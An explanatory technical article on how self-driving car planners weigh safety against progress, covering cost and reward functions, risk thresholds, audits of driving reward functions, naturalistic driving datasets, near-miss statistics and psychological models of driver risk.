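# Setting the Safety and Progress Trade-off of Self-Driving Cars from Human Driving Data

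## What is being set when a car trades safety against progress?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. One part of that software, the planner, repeatedly chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Engineers call a path together with the speed at each point along it a trajectory. Nearly every choice of trajectory trades safety against progress, which means movement towards the destination, usually measured as speed, distance covered or time saved. For example, slowing beside a row of parked vans makes the car less likely to hit a child who runs out between them, but it also delays the car's arrival. The car could avoid hitting anyone by never leaving its parking space, but then it would be useless as transport.

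To trade safety against progress, a planner needs numbers such as weights and risk thresholds. Risk here means the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the severity of the harm, a definition that *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) takes from formal risk analysis. A weight sets how much one feature, such as time or risk, counts in the planner's total. A risk threshold is a level of risk that a trajectory may not exceed while an acceptable alternative exists. Engineers can pick these numbers by hand or try to derive them from naturalistic driving data, which are records of ordinary driving made by instrumented cars, drones or roadside cameras. One method derives a threshold from the records, while another, inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the weights that best explain what the drivers did.

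### From candidates to one trajectory

Many current planners generate a set of candidate trajectories, score each one, and have the car follow the one with the best score. The planner in *SAFER* (2026) scores 270 candidates at each step, and the one in *DriveAnchor* (2026) generates 3,000. The scoring formula is called a cost function if the lowest score is best and a reward function if the highest is best, so a reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

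*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner in which two components each propose a trajectory. The first builds 15 candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions (the centre of the lane, a metre to the left and a metre to the right). It simulates all 15 and proposes the best. The second component is a neural network. A checker then predicts where everyone else on the road will be, assuming they keep their current speed and direction, and rejects any trajectory that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. If both proposals fail, the car brakes hard in a straight line.

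If both remain, the choice depends on a formula. It first lowers the scores of trajectories that overlap with other road users, leave the drivable area, run against traffic or hardly move. It then multiplies the result by a weighted average of three sub-scores, each between 0 and 1. Time-to-collision, the seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction, has a weight of 7, progress has a weight of 5, and comfort has a weight of 2.

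This planner uses both a threshold and weights. The two-second check is a threshold on a proxy for risk. On 1,118 scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark, a simulator test built from recorded traffic, the shared and stricter safety check cut at-fault collisions to 16, from 25 for each component alone. The weights determine how much progress offsets a shorter time-to-collision. The time-to-collision sub-score runs over three seconds, so one second is worth a third of the sub-score's weight of 7, or 2.33 points. All else equal, the planner prefers a trajectory with one second less time-to-collision if it raises the progress sub-score by more than 0.47.

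Le Large and colleagues give time-to-collision the largest weight, 7, because it is the most immediate safety signal available during the planner's scoring. That explains why it ranks first, but not why its weight is 7 rather than 9 or 70. The scoring formula in *PlanWAM* (2026) weights time-to-collision and progress equally, at 5 each.

### Weights, thresholds and the price of risk

Stripped of comfort and traffic rules, the trade-off has two standard forms. The weighted sum lets time and risk compensate for each other:

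$$\text{minimise } \; w_{\text{time}} \times \text{time} + w_{\text{risk}} \times \text{risk}$$

The constraint does not, up to a limit:

$$\text{minimise time subject to } \; \text{risk} \le R_{\max}$$

A later section follows a planner built on a single $R_{\max}$. The two forms look like different philosophies, but a piece of standard mathematics, the Lagrange multiplier, connects them. To solve the constrained problem, one adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ that may not be negative:

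$$L = \text{time} + \lambda \,(\text{risk} - R_{\max})$$

For a fixed λ, minimising this expression is the same as minimising a weighted sum of time and risk, with weights 1 and λ. At the solution, λ equals the number of seconds the car would save if the threshold rose by one unit. Whoever sets a threshold therefore also sets the rate at which the car trades time against risk, knowingly or not.

The price depends on the situation. Take a 100-metre stretch of street, which a car covers in 100/v seconds at v metres per second. Suppose that risk equals kv², where k stands for how dangerous the street is, and that the threshold is 100 units. (The numbers are invented; only the pattern matters.)

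- On an ordinary street with k = 1, the car may drive at 10 metres per second and needs 10 seconds. One more unit of permitted risk would save about 0.05 seconds, so λ is 0.05.
- Outside a school at closing time, with k = 4, the car must slow to 5 metres per second and needs 20 seconds. One more unit would now save 0.1 seconds. The threshold has not moved and the price has doubled.
- On an empty road with k = 0.25, a speed limit of 50 km/h already holds the risk to about 48 units. A higher threshold would save nothing, and λ is zero.

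Now suppose the car instead uses a fixed weight of 0.05 seconds per unit of risk, meaning it accepts up to 0.05 seconds of delay to avoid each unit. On the ordinary street it drives at 10 metres per second, as before. Outside the school it drives at 6.3 metres per second and runs a risk of 159 units, well over the old threshold, because each unit of risk saves more time there. A threshold fixes the amount of risk and lets the exchange rate between time and risk vary from street to street, while a weight does the opposite. A threshold and a weight that give the same speed on one street will give different speeds on the next, so it matters a good deal which of them an analyst tries to infer from human driving.

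When the planner has only a few candidates, a risk threshold can also select a trajectory that no weight on risk would. Suppose three candidates take 10, 16 and 20 seconds, with risks of 10, 6 and 0. A threshold of 6 selects the 16-second trajectory. Any weight high enough to make that trajectory beat the 10-second one makes the 20-second one better still.

Researchers who train driving software also work with a safety weight, λ, that changes. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, one common method adjusts λ during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when the software exceeds its safety limit, λ grows, which increases the penalty for unsafe behaviour. But a single λ applies one constraint to the combined risk of all situations. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety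 in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this does not guarantee safety in any particular situation. Some newer methods therefore learn a separate λ for each situation. In the driving planner of *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), λ is zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of safety and infinite where no action can satisfy the constraint.

### The hidden traffic light

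A worked case with actual figures comes from a Google patent. Teller and Lombrozo (2015), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, imagine a car that has stopped in the right-hand lane behind a large truck. The truck partly hides the traffic light. If the car moved into the left lane, its camera would see the light better, and the car could tell whether the truck is waiting at a red light or has broken down at a green one. The move also exposes the car to some dangers. Goodall reprints the patent's list of them:

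| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle approaching in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses information it has now | 10 | 10% | 1 |
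| Another sensor loses information it has now | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move spoils a planned right turn at the light | 50 | 100% if planned, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |

Each penalty is the magnitude times the probability. With no right turn planned, the penalties total 8. Full knowledge of the light is worth 100 in the patent. The car has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly from behind the truck and a 90% chance from the left lane, so moving over gains 90 − 60 = 30. The score is 30 − 8 = 22, which is above the patent's threshold of 10, so the car moves over. If the route includes a right turn, the penalties total 58, the score is −28, and the car stays behind the truck.

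The same rule can be written as a threshold on risk cost. For the score to exceed 10, the risk cost must be less than the gain minus 10, which means below 20 for a gain of 30 and below 5 for a gain of 15. The same lane change would fail at the lower gain. Teller and Lombrozo explicitly claim a threshold of this kind, which rises and falls with the information the car expects to gain.

The magnitudes settle the case, and they are odd. All four crash rows together come to 6.5, while the spoiled turn alone counts for 50. Hitting a pedestrian counts for 100,000, so one missed turn is as bad as a 1-in-2,000 chance of running someone over. Goodall warns that the magnitudes are only examples, which a deployed system need not use. He also quotes official figures that could replace them. The US Department of Transportation then recommended 9.4 million dollars for preventing a death and 13.30 dollars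 for an hour of a traveller's time. On those figures, a five-minute detour for one passenger costs about 1.11 dollars, and a death is as bad as about 8.5 million detours. Some pedestrians survive being hit, but that cannot explain the gap between 2,000 and 8.5 million. With the official ratio, the car might well have changed lanes differently, and no one could have identified the patent's ratio as wrong from the structure of the calculation.

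### How many crashes a reward function permits

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found a way to flag it. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. These were every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus some from respected venues devoted to automated driving. They chose 10 for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the researchers for details that the publications left out. They could do the calculation for nine of the 10. This is a small sample of published research and is not direct evidence about the software in commercial cars.

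The method compares a drive in which the car stays parked, one in which it reaches its destination, and one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rank the crash last, but seven of the nine reward functions gave it a higher total than staying parked. One of those seven came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards. In the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, for example, each metre of progress added one point, while completely wrecking the car subtracted 0.00002 points. On a one-kilometre trip, the crash earned about 501 points, compared with zero for staying parked.

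The two reward functions that passed needed a finer test. Write G for the total reward of a drive, and let p be the share of drives that succeed, with the rest ending in the halfway crash. The indifference point is the p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

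At that point the car drives p/(1 − p) full trips for each crash, plus half of the trip that ends in the crash, so the distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip.

One of the two is a reward function that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for crossing intersections. Every 0.2 seconds subtracts 0.01, a collision subtracts 10, and reaching the far side adds 1. Knox and colleagues assume a crossing of about 20 metres that takes four seconds. A successful crossing then totals 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit −1. Setting off and waiting have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is about five successful crossings for each crash. Setting off therefore scores higher than waiting as long as the car travels more than 0.11 kilometres per collision.

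The stricter of the two, from a system called LeTS-Drive, comes out at 1.02 kilometres per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far people drive between police-reported crashes. They took the crash rate of US drivers aged 16–17, the age group with the worst record, and multiplied it by 37 to represent a driver of that age over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than this drunk teenager's, and even LeTS-Drive's allows a car to crash 2,000 times as often as that driver.

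An indifference point is the worst crash record at which the reward still favours driving. It is not the trained car's crash rate, because a learner with either reward still does better by avoiding a crash. It also depends on incidental choices. Raising the time limit from 20 seconds to 60, with everything else unchanged, lowers the Isele figure from 110 metres to under 50. The human figures, meanwhile, leave out unreported crashes. These corrections are small compared with a gap of three orders of magnitude or more. To match the drunk teenager's roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision, the Isele reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

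One argument for a low crash penalty is that a car losing 180,000 points per crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Those reward functions are no longer current, but newer ones have the same problem. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the functions they reviewed simply added their terms together, that none adapted to the driving context, and that the checks of Knox and colleagues were still the only framework for validating a reward. In the reward of Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, a completed route earns 100 points, and a collision ends the drive and subtracts 1, so a car that crashes halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0. They keep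 the penalty small on purpose, so that the learner is not penalized for starting to drive, and the trained planner beat earlier reinforcement-learning planners on a CARLA benchmark by a wide margin. The reward works as a training signal but fails the first test as a statement of how much risk is acceptable. The reward in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision, after which the drive continues, so a simulated car that hits someone and still arrives scores higher than one that never sets out. Sisask (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, drew the collision weight at random between 0 and 1 for each simulated car, in order to fill the roads with different kinds of driver.

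A scoring rule can also reward too much caution. Until a recent revision, CARLA's public leaderboard took the share of the route a car completed and multiplied it by a penalty for every infraction. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) shows that a car with a high enough rate of infractions scored best by stopping early.

### Why look to human drivers?

Hand-picked numbers mostly come from trial and error. All eight research teams that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the terms or weights until the trained car behaved acceptably. More trial and error will not determine what "acceptably" should mean. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that, for learning systems in general, engineers have to specify what counts as right before the software can learn it.

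Prices from public policy are one outside source for setting the trade-off. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, and the official values of a life and of an hour would supply some of the figures. Those values don't determine how much room to leave a cyclist on a narrow road, or how long to wait at a junction before edging out. Human drivers make such decisions all day, cameras record them, and other road users have learned what to expect. Goodall allows for magnitudes that engineers calibrate until the car's driving seems reasonable and predictable, and a competent human driver is the obvious model for that. Even the audit of reward functions had to use human crash records as its benchmark.

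Knox and colleagues list learning from demonstrations among the alternatives to setting rewards by hand, but they see no evident way to check a learned reward function without already knowing the right one, which nobody does for driving.

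## What do records of human driving contain, and what do they leave out?

Researchers record ordinary driving mainly by fitting volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors, filming a stretch of road from above, or saving what the sensors of a self-driving test fleet detect. A camera inside a car shows what the driver was doing but little of the surrounding traffic, while drone footage shows all the traffic on that stretch but not the drivers.

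### Cars fitted with cameras

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) reports on the first large study with instrumented cars. The team at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with radar, accelerometers, GPS and five video channels, one showing the driver's face. People drove the cars for about a year, with no instructions and no experimenter on board. They seem to have stopped minding the equipment within the first hour, since the recordings include severe drowsiness, aggressive driving and traffic violations.

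The second US Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) did the same with 3,362 volunteers' vehicles at six sites. According to the collection report from National Academies Press, the vehicles covered 49.7 million miles, but consenting drivers made only about 81% of the trips. The Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* reports about 35 million miles in the data file.

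A million hours of video is too much for people to watch, so software searches for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, and people review what it finds. Hankey, Perez and McClafferty (2016), in *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database*, ran a dozen such searches over 5.5 million trip files and confirmed 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. Another account of the same study, *Second strategic highway research program naturalistic driving study methods*, gives more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes. The second crash count is about a quarter higher than the first, but the second near-crash count is about two and a half times as high, so the number of near-crashes depends heavily on how people look for them.

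### Traffic filmed from above

The US Department of Transportation collected the best-known set of this kind, Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), in 2005 and 2006. Cameras on tall buildings filmed two California freeways and two city streets, and software extracted each vehicle's position every tenth of a second. The resulting data contain impossible events. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) mentions vehicles that appear to collide when they did not, and *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) shows a driver apparently switching between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. Coifman and Li (2017) concluded in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that cleaning the published data could not correct the errors. Much of the research on how drivers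 follow and overtake each other nonetheless relies on NGSIM.

Drones gave better pictures. Krajewski and colleagues made highD by hovering a drone beside German motorways, and recorded vehicle positions with an error of about one pixel, or 10 centimetres. For *INTERACTION Dataset*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) filmed roundabouts, junctions and merges in several countries, mostly by drone. They picked busy places at rush hour to catch drivers competing for space. For *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset*, Han, Ji and colleagues (2026) used 16 drones at once to follow vehicles along 4.5 kilometres of freeway in Nanjing, about ten times the length that highD covers.

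Small errors in position still matter, because speed and acceleration are calculated from differences between positions. *Beyond Lanes* (2026) checked drone tracks against hand-marked ones and found an average error of 0.225 metres along the road and 0.048 metres across it. If an error of 0.225 metres appears in one frame and disappears a tenth of a second later, it creates a false speed of 2.25 metres per second and a false acceleration of more than twice that of gravity. The effect is usually smaller, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to be similar, and researchers also smooth the tracks. But too much smoothing erases the brief hard braking that safety analysts most want to see.

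### Logs from self-driving fleets

A test car's log contains the car's path and whatever its cameras, laser scanners and radar detect nearby. Widely used collections of these logs include Waymo's Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan, the source of the benchmark on which Le Large and colleagues tested their planner. The newest releases are larger or cover more countries. NVIDIA's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* (2026) describes 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses footage that the company NATIX gathered in 28 countries between June and December 2025. The first 100 hours of that footage are public.

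These logs cover many places but rarely show the same place twice. Zhan and colleagues point out that they also miss road users the sensors could not detect, including some who influenced the drivers in view. The driver of a test car knows about the recording, and other people may recognise the car by its sensors and treat it differently.

| Dataset | Coverage | Amount | Detail and known faults |
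|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car | 241 drivers, Washington area | 43,000 hours, 3.2 million km | Start-up delays and faults left 13 of 82 crashes incomplete |
| SHRP 2 | 3,542 drivers, six US states | Over 1 million hours of video, 56 million km | Event counts depend on the search method |
| NGSIM (freeways) | Two sites, 500–640 m each | 1.5 hours | 10 positions a second; false collisions and accelerations |
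| highD | 110,000 vehicles, six sites | 16.5 hours, 45,000 km | 25 frames a second; error about 10 cm |
| INTERACTION | 40,054 vehicles, 11 sites | 16.5 hours | 10 positions a second; smoothed tracks |
| nuPlan | Test cars and nearby traffic | 1,200 hours | Hidden road users missing |
| Waymo Open Motion | Test cars and nearby traffic, six US cities | About 570 hours | 10 positions a second; hidden road users missing |

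The driver count for SHRP 2 comes from *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology*, and the hours for nuPlan from *ARETE* (2026).

Recent records of human driving also contain some driving by machines. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses the US government's successor to NGSIM, which includes partly automated cars in the traffic at its Washington sites. An analyst who wants to study only human choices has to remove those cars.

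### Measuring how close a collision came

Since the records contain so few collisions, analysts use conflict indicators, which measure how close two road users came to one. Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 40 metres behind a truck travelling at 22 metres per second. The car gains 8 metres on the truck every second, so the time-to-collision (TTC) is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}} = \frac{40}{30 - 22} = 5 \text{ seconds}$$

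Time headway is the time the car needs to reach the spot where the back of the truck is now, which is 40/30, or 1.3 seconds. It doesn't depend on the truck's speed. If the truck also travelled at 30 metres per second, the gap would never close and the TTC would be infinite, but the headway would still be 1.3 seconds, and the car would be at risk of hitting the truck if the truck braked hard.

Post-encroachment time suits crossing paths and measures the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other arriving there. If a cyclist clears the point at 12.0 seconds and a car reaches it at 13.4, the post-encroachment time is 1.4 seconds. It describes what actually happened, including any reactions, whereas TTC is a forecast that assumes nobody reacts.

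All three depend on measured motion, and a speed error of up to 2.25 metres per second in either direction would put the TTC in the truck example anywhere from 3.9 to 7 seconds. Even with perfect measurements, near-crashes would be hard to identify. Dingus and colleagues gave up trying to define a near-crash by numbers alone and had a person watch the video, because cars moved in virtually the same way in near-crashes as in common driving situations with no special risk.

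### Why there are almost no crashes

Drivers in the 100-Car study had 82 crashes in about two million miles, or one per 39,000 kilometres, counting slight contacts and tyres striking kerbs. The police learned of only 15 of them. In *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles across Diverse Driving Contexts*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues give a US average of 1.9 crashes per million miles. At that rate, the expected number of crashes in the 45,000 kilometres of driving in highD is about 0.05. INTERACTION does contain a slight collision, but Zhan and colleagues chose their sites for traffic conflicts, so it is weak evidence of how often people collide elsewhere.

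The recorded crashes also leave out some kinds of risk. Among the 69 fully recorded crashes in the 100-Car study, none involved a pedestrian, a cyclist or a merging vehicle. The study recorded six near-crashes with pedestrians and none with cyclists, so a year of driving by 100 cars provides almost no data on how dangerous it is to pass a cyclist too closely.

A record without collisions does still limit how likely a collision can be. Suppose each cut-in (a lane change into the gap ahead of another vehicle) has the same probability p of ending in a collision, independently of the rest. The probability of seeing no collision in n cut-ins is then

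$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If each cut-in has probability p of causing a collision, the chance of seeing no collisions in n cut-ins falls to 5% when np is about 3. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, a shortcut known as the rule of three. With no collision in 100,000 cut-ins, the bound is 3 in 100,000.

An engineer cannot tell from this record whether a planner's threshold of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷ is closer to human practice. The chance of a record with no collisions would be 37% if the true probability were 10⁻⁵, and 99% if it were 10⁻⁷. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million cut-ins without a collision. highD contains 5,600 complete lane changes in 16.5 hours, so even if every lane change counted as a cut-in, a drone would have to film continuously for ten years at that rate. The number needed is higher still, because cut-ins by the same drivers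 at the same place are not independent.

Police files cover enough driving to estimate the probability of a crash. Shetty and colleagues counted 115 left-turn crashes in nine years along a stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway in California and divided them by the roughly 147 million left turns made there, which gave a probability of 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ per turn. The probability was about 39 times as high at one junction (6.7 × 10⁻⁶) as at another (1.7 × 10⁻⁷), so an average over many places can be precise and still be wrong for most of them. Police files also don't record which gaps drivers accepted or refused, which is the information a planner needs.

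### Extrapolating from near misses

Driving records contain few crashes, but analysts can use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare extremes, to estimate crash rates from near misses. They measure how quickly near misses become rarer as they become closer, and extend that curve to the point of collision. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of floods higher than any on record.

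Al-Haideri, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety*, describe an influential version called peak over threshold. With post-encroachment time as the indicator, it works as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off u, say 1.5 seconds, and discard every encounter above it.
2. For each remaining encounter, compute how far it falls below the cut-off.
3. Fit a standard curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to these shortfalls. It has a scale σ, which sets their typical size, and a shape ξ, which sets how fast large ones die out.
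4. Read off the probability of a shortfall as large as u itself, where the post-encroachment time is zero and the road users collide.

In symbols,

$$P(\text{collision}) = P(\text{below } u) \times \left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

As an invented example, suppose that 1% of encounters fall below 1.5 seconds and that σ is 0.3. A shape of −0.10 gives a collision probability of about 10⁻⁵, a shape of −0.17 gives about 10⁻⁷, and a shape of −0.20 gives zero. The distribution of near misses is much the same under all three curves, so the analyst needs a great many near misses to tell the shapes apart.

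The method also assumes that near misses are independent of each other and follow one distribution, which Al-Haideri and colleagues consider doubtful for trajectory data. A more serious assumption is that near misses and crashes have the same causes. A driver who deliberately drives through a small gap under full control produces a very short post-encroachment time, but most crashes begin when someone fails to notice something.

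The 100-Car data give reason to worry about this. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, most near-crashes and milder incidents happened while that vehicle was moving, but it was standing still in all 14 crashes that Dingus and colleagues analysed. The ratio of near-crashes to crashes also varied by type of conflict, from 115 to 1 for vehicles in the next lane to 25 to 1 for vehicles ahead and 6 to 9 for objects on the road. The crash counts include slight contacts, which distorts the ratios somewhat. Still, predicting crashes from near-crashes would have required treating each type of conflict separately.

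### What the records omit

Data on ordinary driving are plentiful, but they show what a car did and seldom why. If drone footage shows a car closing on a queue until the TTC falls to 1.5 seconds and then braking, the driver may have thought the risk acceptable or may have been reading a message. In the 100-Car study, a camera facing the driver showed that the driver had looked away just before almost 80% of crashes and 65% of near-crashes. highD has no such camera, so an analyst who treats every short TTC in it as a choice will mistake some lapses of attention for willingness to take risks.

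Drone footage also shows road users the driver could not see, such as a cyclist behind a parked van. Fleet logs are better for identifying what was hidden from the test car, because researchers can partly reconstruct it from the position of the sensors.

The purpose of a trip is harder to recover. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the driver's intentions and destination "latent", meaning that they guide the driving but do not appear in the measured positions and speeds. highD records the typical vehicle for 13.6 seconds. The recording does not show whether the driver was late for a flight or out for a Sunday drive, although the value of a saved minute depends on it. SHRP 2 records whole trips, but not when the driver had to arrive.

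A record shows the option a driver took but not the ones the driver turned down, which are also part of the trade-off. Huang and colleagues fill this gap by generating candidate trajectories with different lanes and speeds and assuming that the driver considered them. This is reasonable on a motorway, where there are few options. But at a busy junction, a driver might have thought of waiting, waving somebody through or taking another street, and the analyst has to guess which ones.

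The records also leave out some people, places and conditions. Dingus and colleagues recruited extra drivers under 25 and extra high-mileage drivers to capture more crashes, and their data include little driving on rural roads. SHRP 2 overrepresents young drivers, old drivers and new cars, according to a companion report from National Academies Press. The report recommends weighting the data to match the national population. This can correct for age, because the study includes some drivers of every age, but it can't account for people who would never volunteer to be filmed. Drone footage can't be weighted by age because it doesn't show how old the drivers are.

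These recordings also leave out bad weather and darkness. Krajewski and colleagues flew their drone for highD only on sunny, windless days between 8 am and 5 pm, and Han and colleagues flew only on two sunny mornings. Because highD contains no night driving and no rain, reweighting its data cannot show how much German drivers slow down on a rainy night.

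## Do human drivers keep risk below a threshold, or trade it against time?

Estimating a risk threshold from driving records assumes that drivers have one, while estimating weights for risk and time assumes that drivers will accept a little more risk whenever it saves them enough time. Psychologists have mostly argued for some form of threshold or a fixed target level of risk, and economists have argued for the trade-off.

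### What the psychological theories predict

In 1938 James Gibson and Laurence Crooks proposed that a driver perceives a "field of safe travel", which consists of the paths the car can take unimpeded. The theory is qualitative. It predicts that drivers will change course when something blocks part of the field, but not how small a field they will put up with. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, describe how later theories filled this gap by naming something that the driver regulates:

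- In Gerald Wilde's risk homeostasis theory, drivers hold perceived risk at a target, much as a thermostat holds a temperature.
- In Ray Fuller's theory, they hold the difficulty of the driving task steady instead.
- In Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala's theory, they leave speed and position alone until perceived risk passes a personal limit, and only then correct.

If engineers widen a quiet lane where everybody already feels safe, Wilde's theory predicts that drivers will speed up until the risk is back at its target, and Fuller's predicts that they will speed up until driving is as demanding as before. Näätänen and Summala's theory predicts that they will keep the same speed and let the car wander further from the centre of the lane. In the published experiments that Kolekar and colleagues collected, people in wider lanes drove faster and also wandered more. The extra speed fits all three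 theories if the narrow lane had already pushed drivers to their limit.

Kolekar and colleagues think the wandering is evidence against homeostasis, because a driver who holds risk at a fixed level should follow a fixed line, such as the centre of the lane. This objection is strongest if drivers control risk only by steering. A driver could also wander and keep risk constant by adjusting speed, although that seems laborious.

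Fuller's theory differs from the other two when the danger of leaving the lane changes but the difficulty of steering does not. A lane beside deep water, for example, is no harder to follow than the same lane beside grass. Difficulty alone does not explain the results of a simulator experiment by Dunning and colleagues, which Kolekar and colleagues use for comparison. People with water on one side and grass on the other kept nearer to the grass, and they drove more slowly when there was water on both sides.

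Fuller later treated difficulty as a sign of how risky driving feels, and replaced the single target with a preferred range. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) turned this version into a formula. It measures how much a car would have to change its velocity to avoid a potential collision, and adds a factor for the severity of the crash. The formula generally matched people's ratings of risk better than three rival models. But the ratings concern partly automated driving, so they are evidence of how risky it feels, not of how drivers respond to risk.

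### The Driver's Risk Field

Kolekar and colleagues built the threshold theory into a working model. At each moment it assumes that the driver will hold the present speed v and steering angle δ, which takes a car with wheelbase L around a circle of radius R = L/tan δ. Since the driver's perception and steering are imprecise, the car may end up somewhat off this path. The Driver's Risk Field gives every nearby point (x, y) a value for how strongly the driver expects to be there:

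$$z(x,y) = a(s)\,\exp\left(\frac{-\left(\sqrt{(x-x_c)^2+(y-y_c)^2}-R\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here (x_c, y_c) is the centre of the circle, so the inner bracket is the point's distance from the predicted path, and s is the distance along that path. The field is highest on the path and falls off to either side in a bell curve. Its height a and width σ depend on s:

$$a(s) = p\,(s - v\,t_{la})^2 \qquad\qquad \sigma_i = (m + k_i|\delta|)\,s + c$$

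The look-ahead time t_la sets how far the field reaches, and p sets its steepness. The field's width starts at c, a quarter of the car's width, and grows with distance and steering angle. The parameter k has separate values for the inside and outside of a bend. If the field spreads more towards the outside, the model cuts corners, as people do.

With the fitted values (p = 0.0064 and t_la = 3.5 seconds), a car at 20 metres per second has a field 70 metres long, whose height falls from 31 at the car to 7.8 at 35 metres. At 10 metres per second, the field ends at 35 metres. A stationary car 35 metres ahead therefore adds to the driver's perceived risk only at the higher speed.

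The model then multiplies the field by a map of costs and adds up the result over all points of a grid:

$$C = \sum_{x,y} \text{cost}(x,y) \times z(x,y)$$

Kolekar and colleagues set the cost of the driver's own lane at 0 and of the ground outside the lane boundary at 500. Relative to these, they fitted costs of 2,500 for another car and 3.5 for an overtaking lane. They assumed that the cost of an oncoming lane is four times that of an overtaking lane.

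They interpret z as the driver's belief about the probability of being at a point, but a height of 31 cannot be a probability. C has no natural unit, so nobody can convert a threshold on C into crashes per kilometre.

A simple controller turns C into driving. It compares C with a personal threshold C_t, and the speed v with the speed V_des that the driver would choose on an open, straight road:

- If both are below their limits, the car speeds up by a fixed fraction of V_des − v and follows the direction of the road.
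- If the risk is too high but the speed is below V_des, the model looks for a steering angle that brings the risk under the threshold. If it finds one, it steers just enough to reach the threshold and keeps accelerating. Otherwise it takes the angle with the lowest risk and slows down.
- If the risk is acceptable but the speed is above V_des, the car slows towards V_des.
- If both are too high, it takes the angle with the lowest risk and slows down on both counts.

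Unlike a weighted sum of risk and time, the threshold model assumes that drivers give up no speed to reduce risk once it is below the threshold.

The parameters come from one volunteer, a 25-year-old man in a driving simulator. He drove the track ten times as he normally would and ten times after being told to drive faster. Kolekar and colleagues then searched for the values that best reproduced his steering, speed and position. The shape of the field comes from an earlier experiment with eight drivers, which *Quantifying the Individual Differences of Driver' Risk Perception with Just Four Interpretable Parameters* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) describes and reanalyses. Each driver approached obstacles in 77 different positions at 25 metres per second and said aloud how much steering seemed necessary. This is closer to what Fuller calls difficulty than to danger. Judging by their steering,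 the drivers looked 4.2 seconds ahead on average, but some looked only three seconds ahead.

Kolekar and colleagues then ran the model through seven scenarios and compared it with published studies of human drivers.

| Scenario | Behaviour of the model | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Curves with radii of 100–400 m | Cuts tight curves more and takes them more slowly | Same trends on real roads |
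| Lanes 2.5–4 m wide | Drives faster and wanders more in wide lanes | Same trends in simulators |
| Parked car jutting 0.9 or 1.4 m into the road | Moves away and slows | Same trends in a simulator |
| Row of parked cars beside the lane | Moves away from a row on one side, slows more for rows on both | Same trends in a simulator, with water in place of cars |
| Following a car at 12.5 or 15 m/s | Keeps nearly the same time headway at both speeds | Same trend on real roads, with shorter headways |
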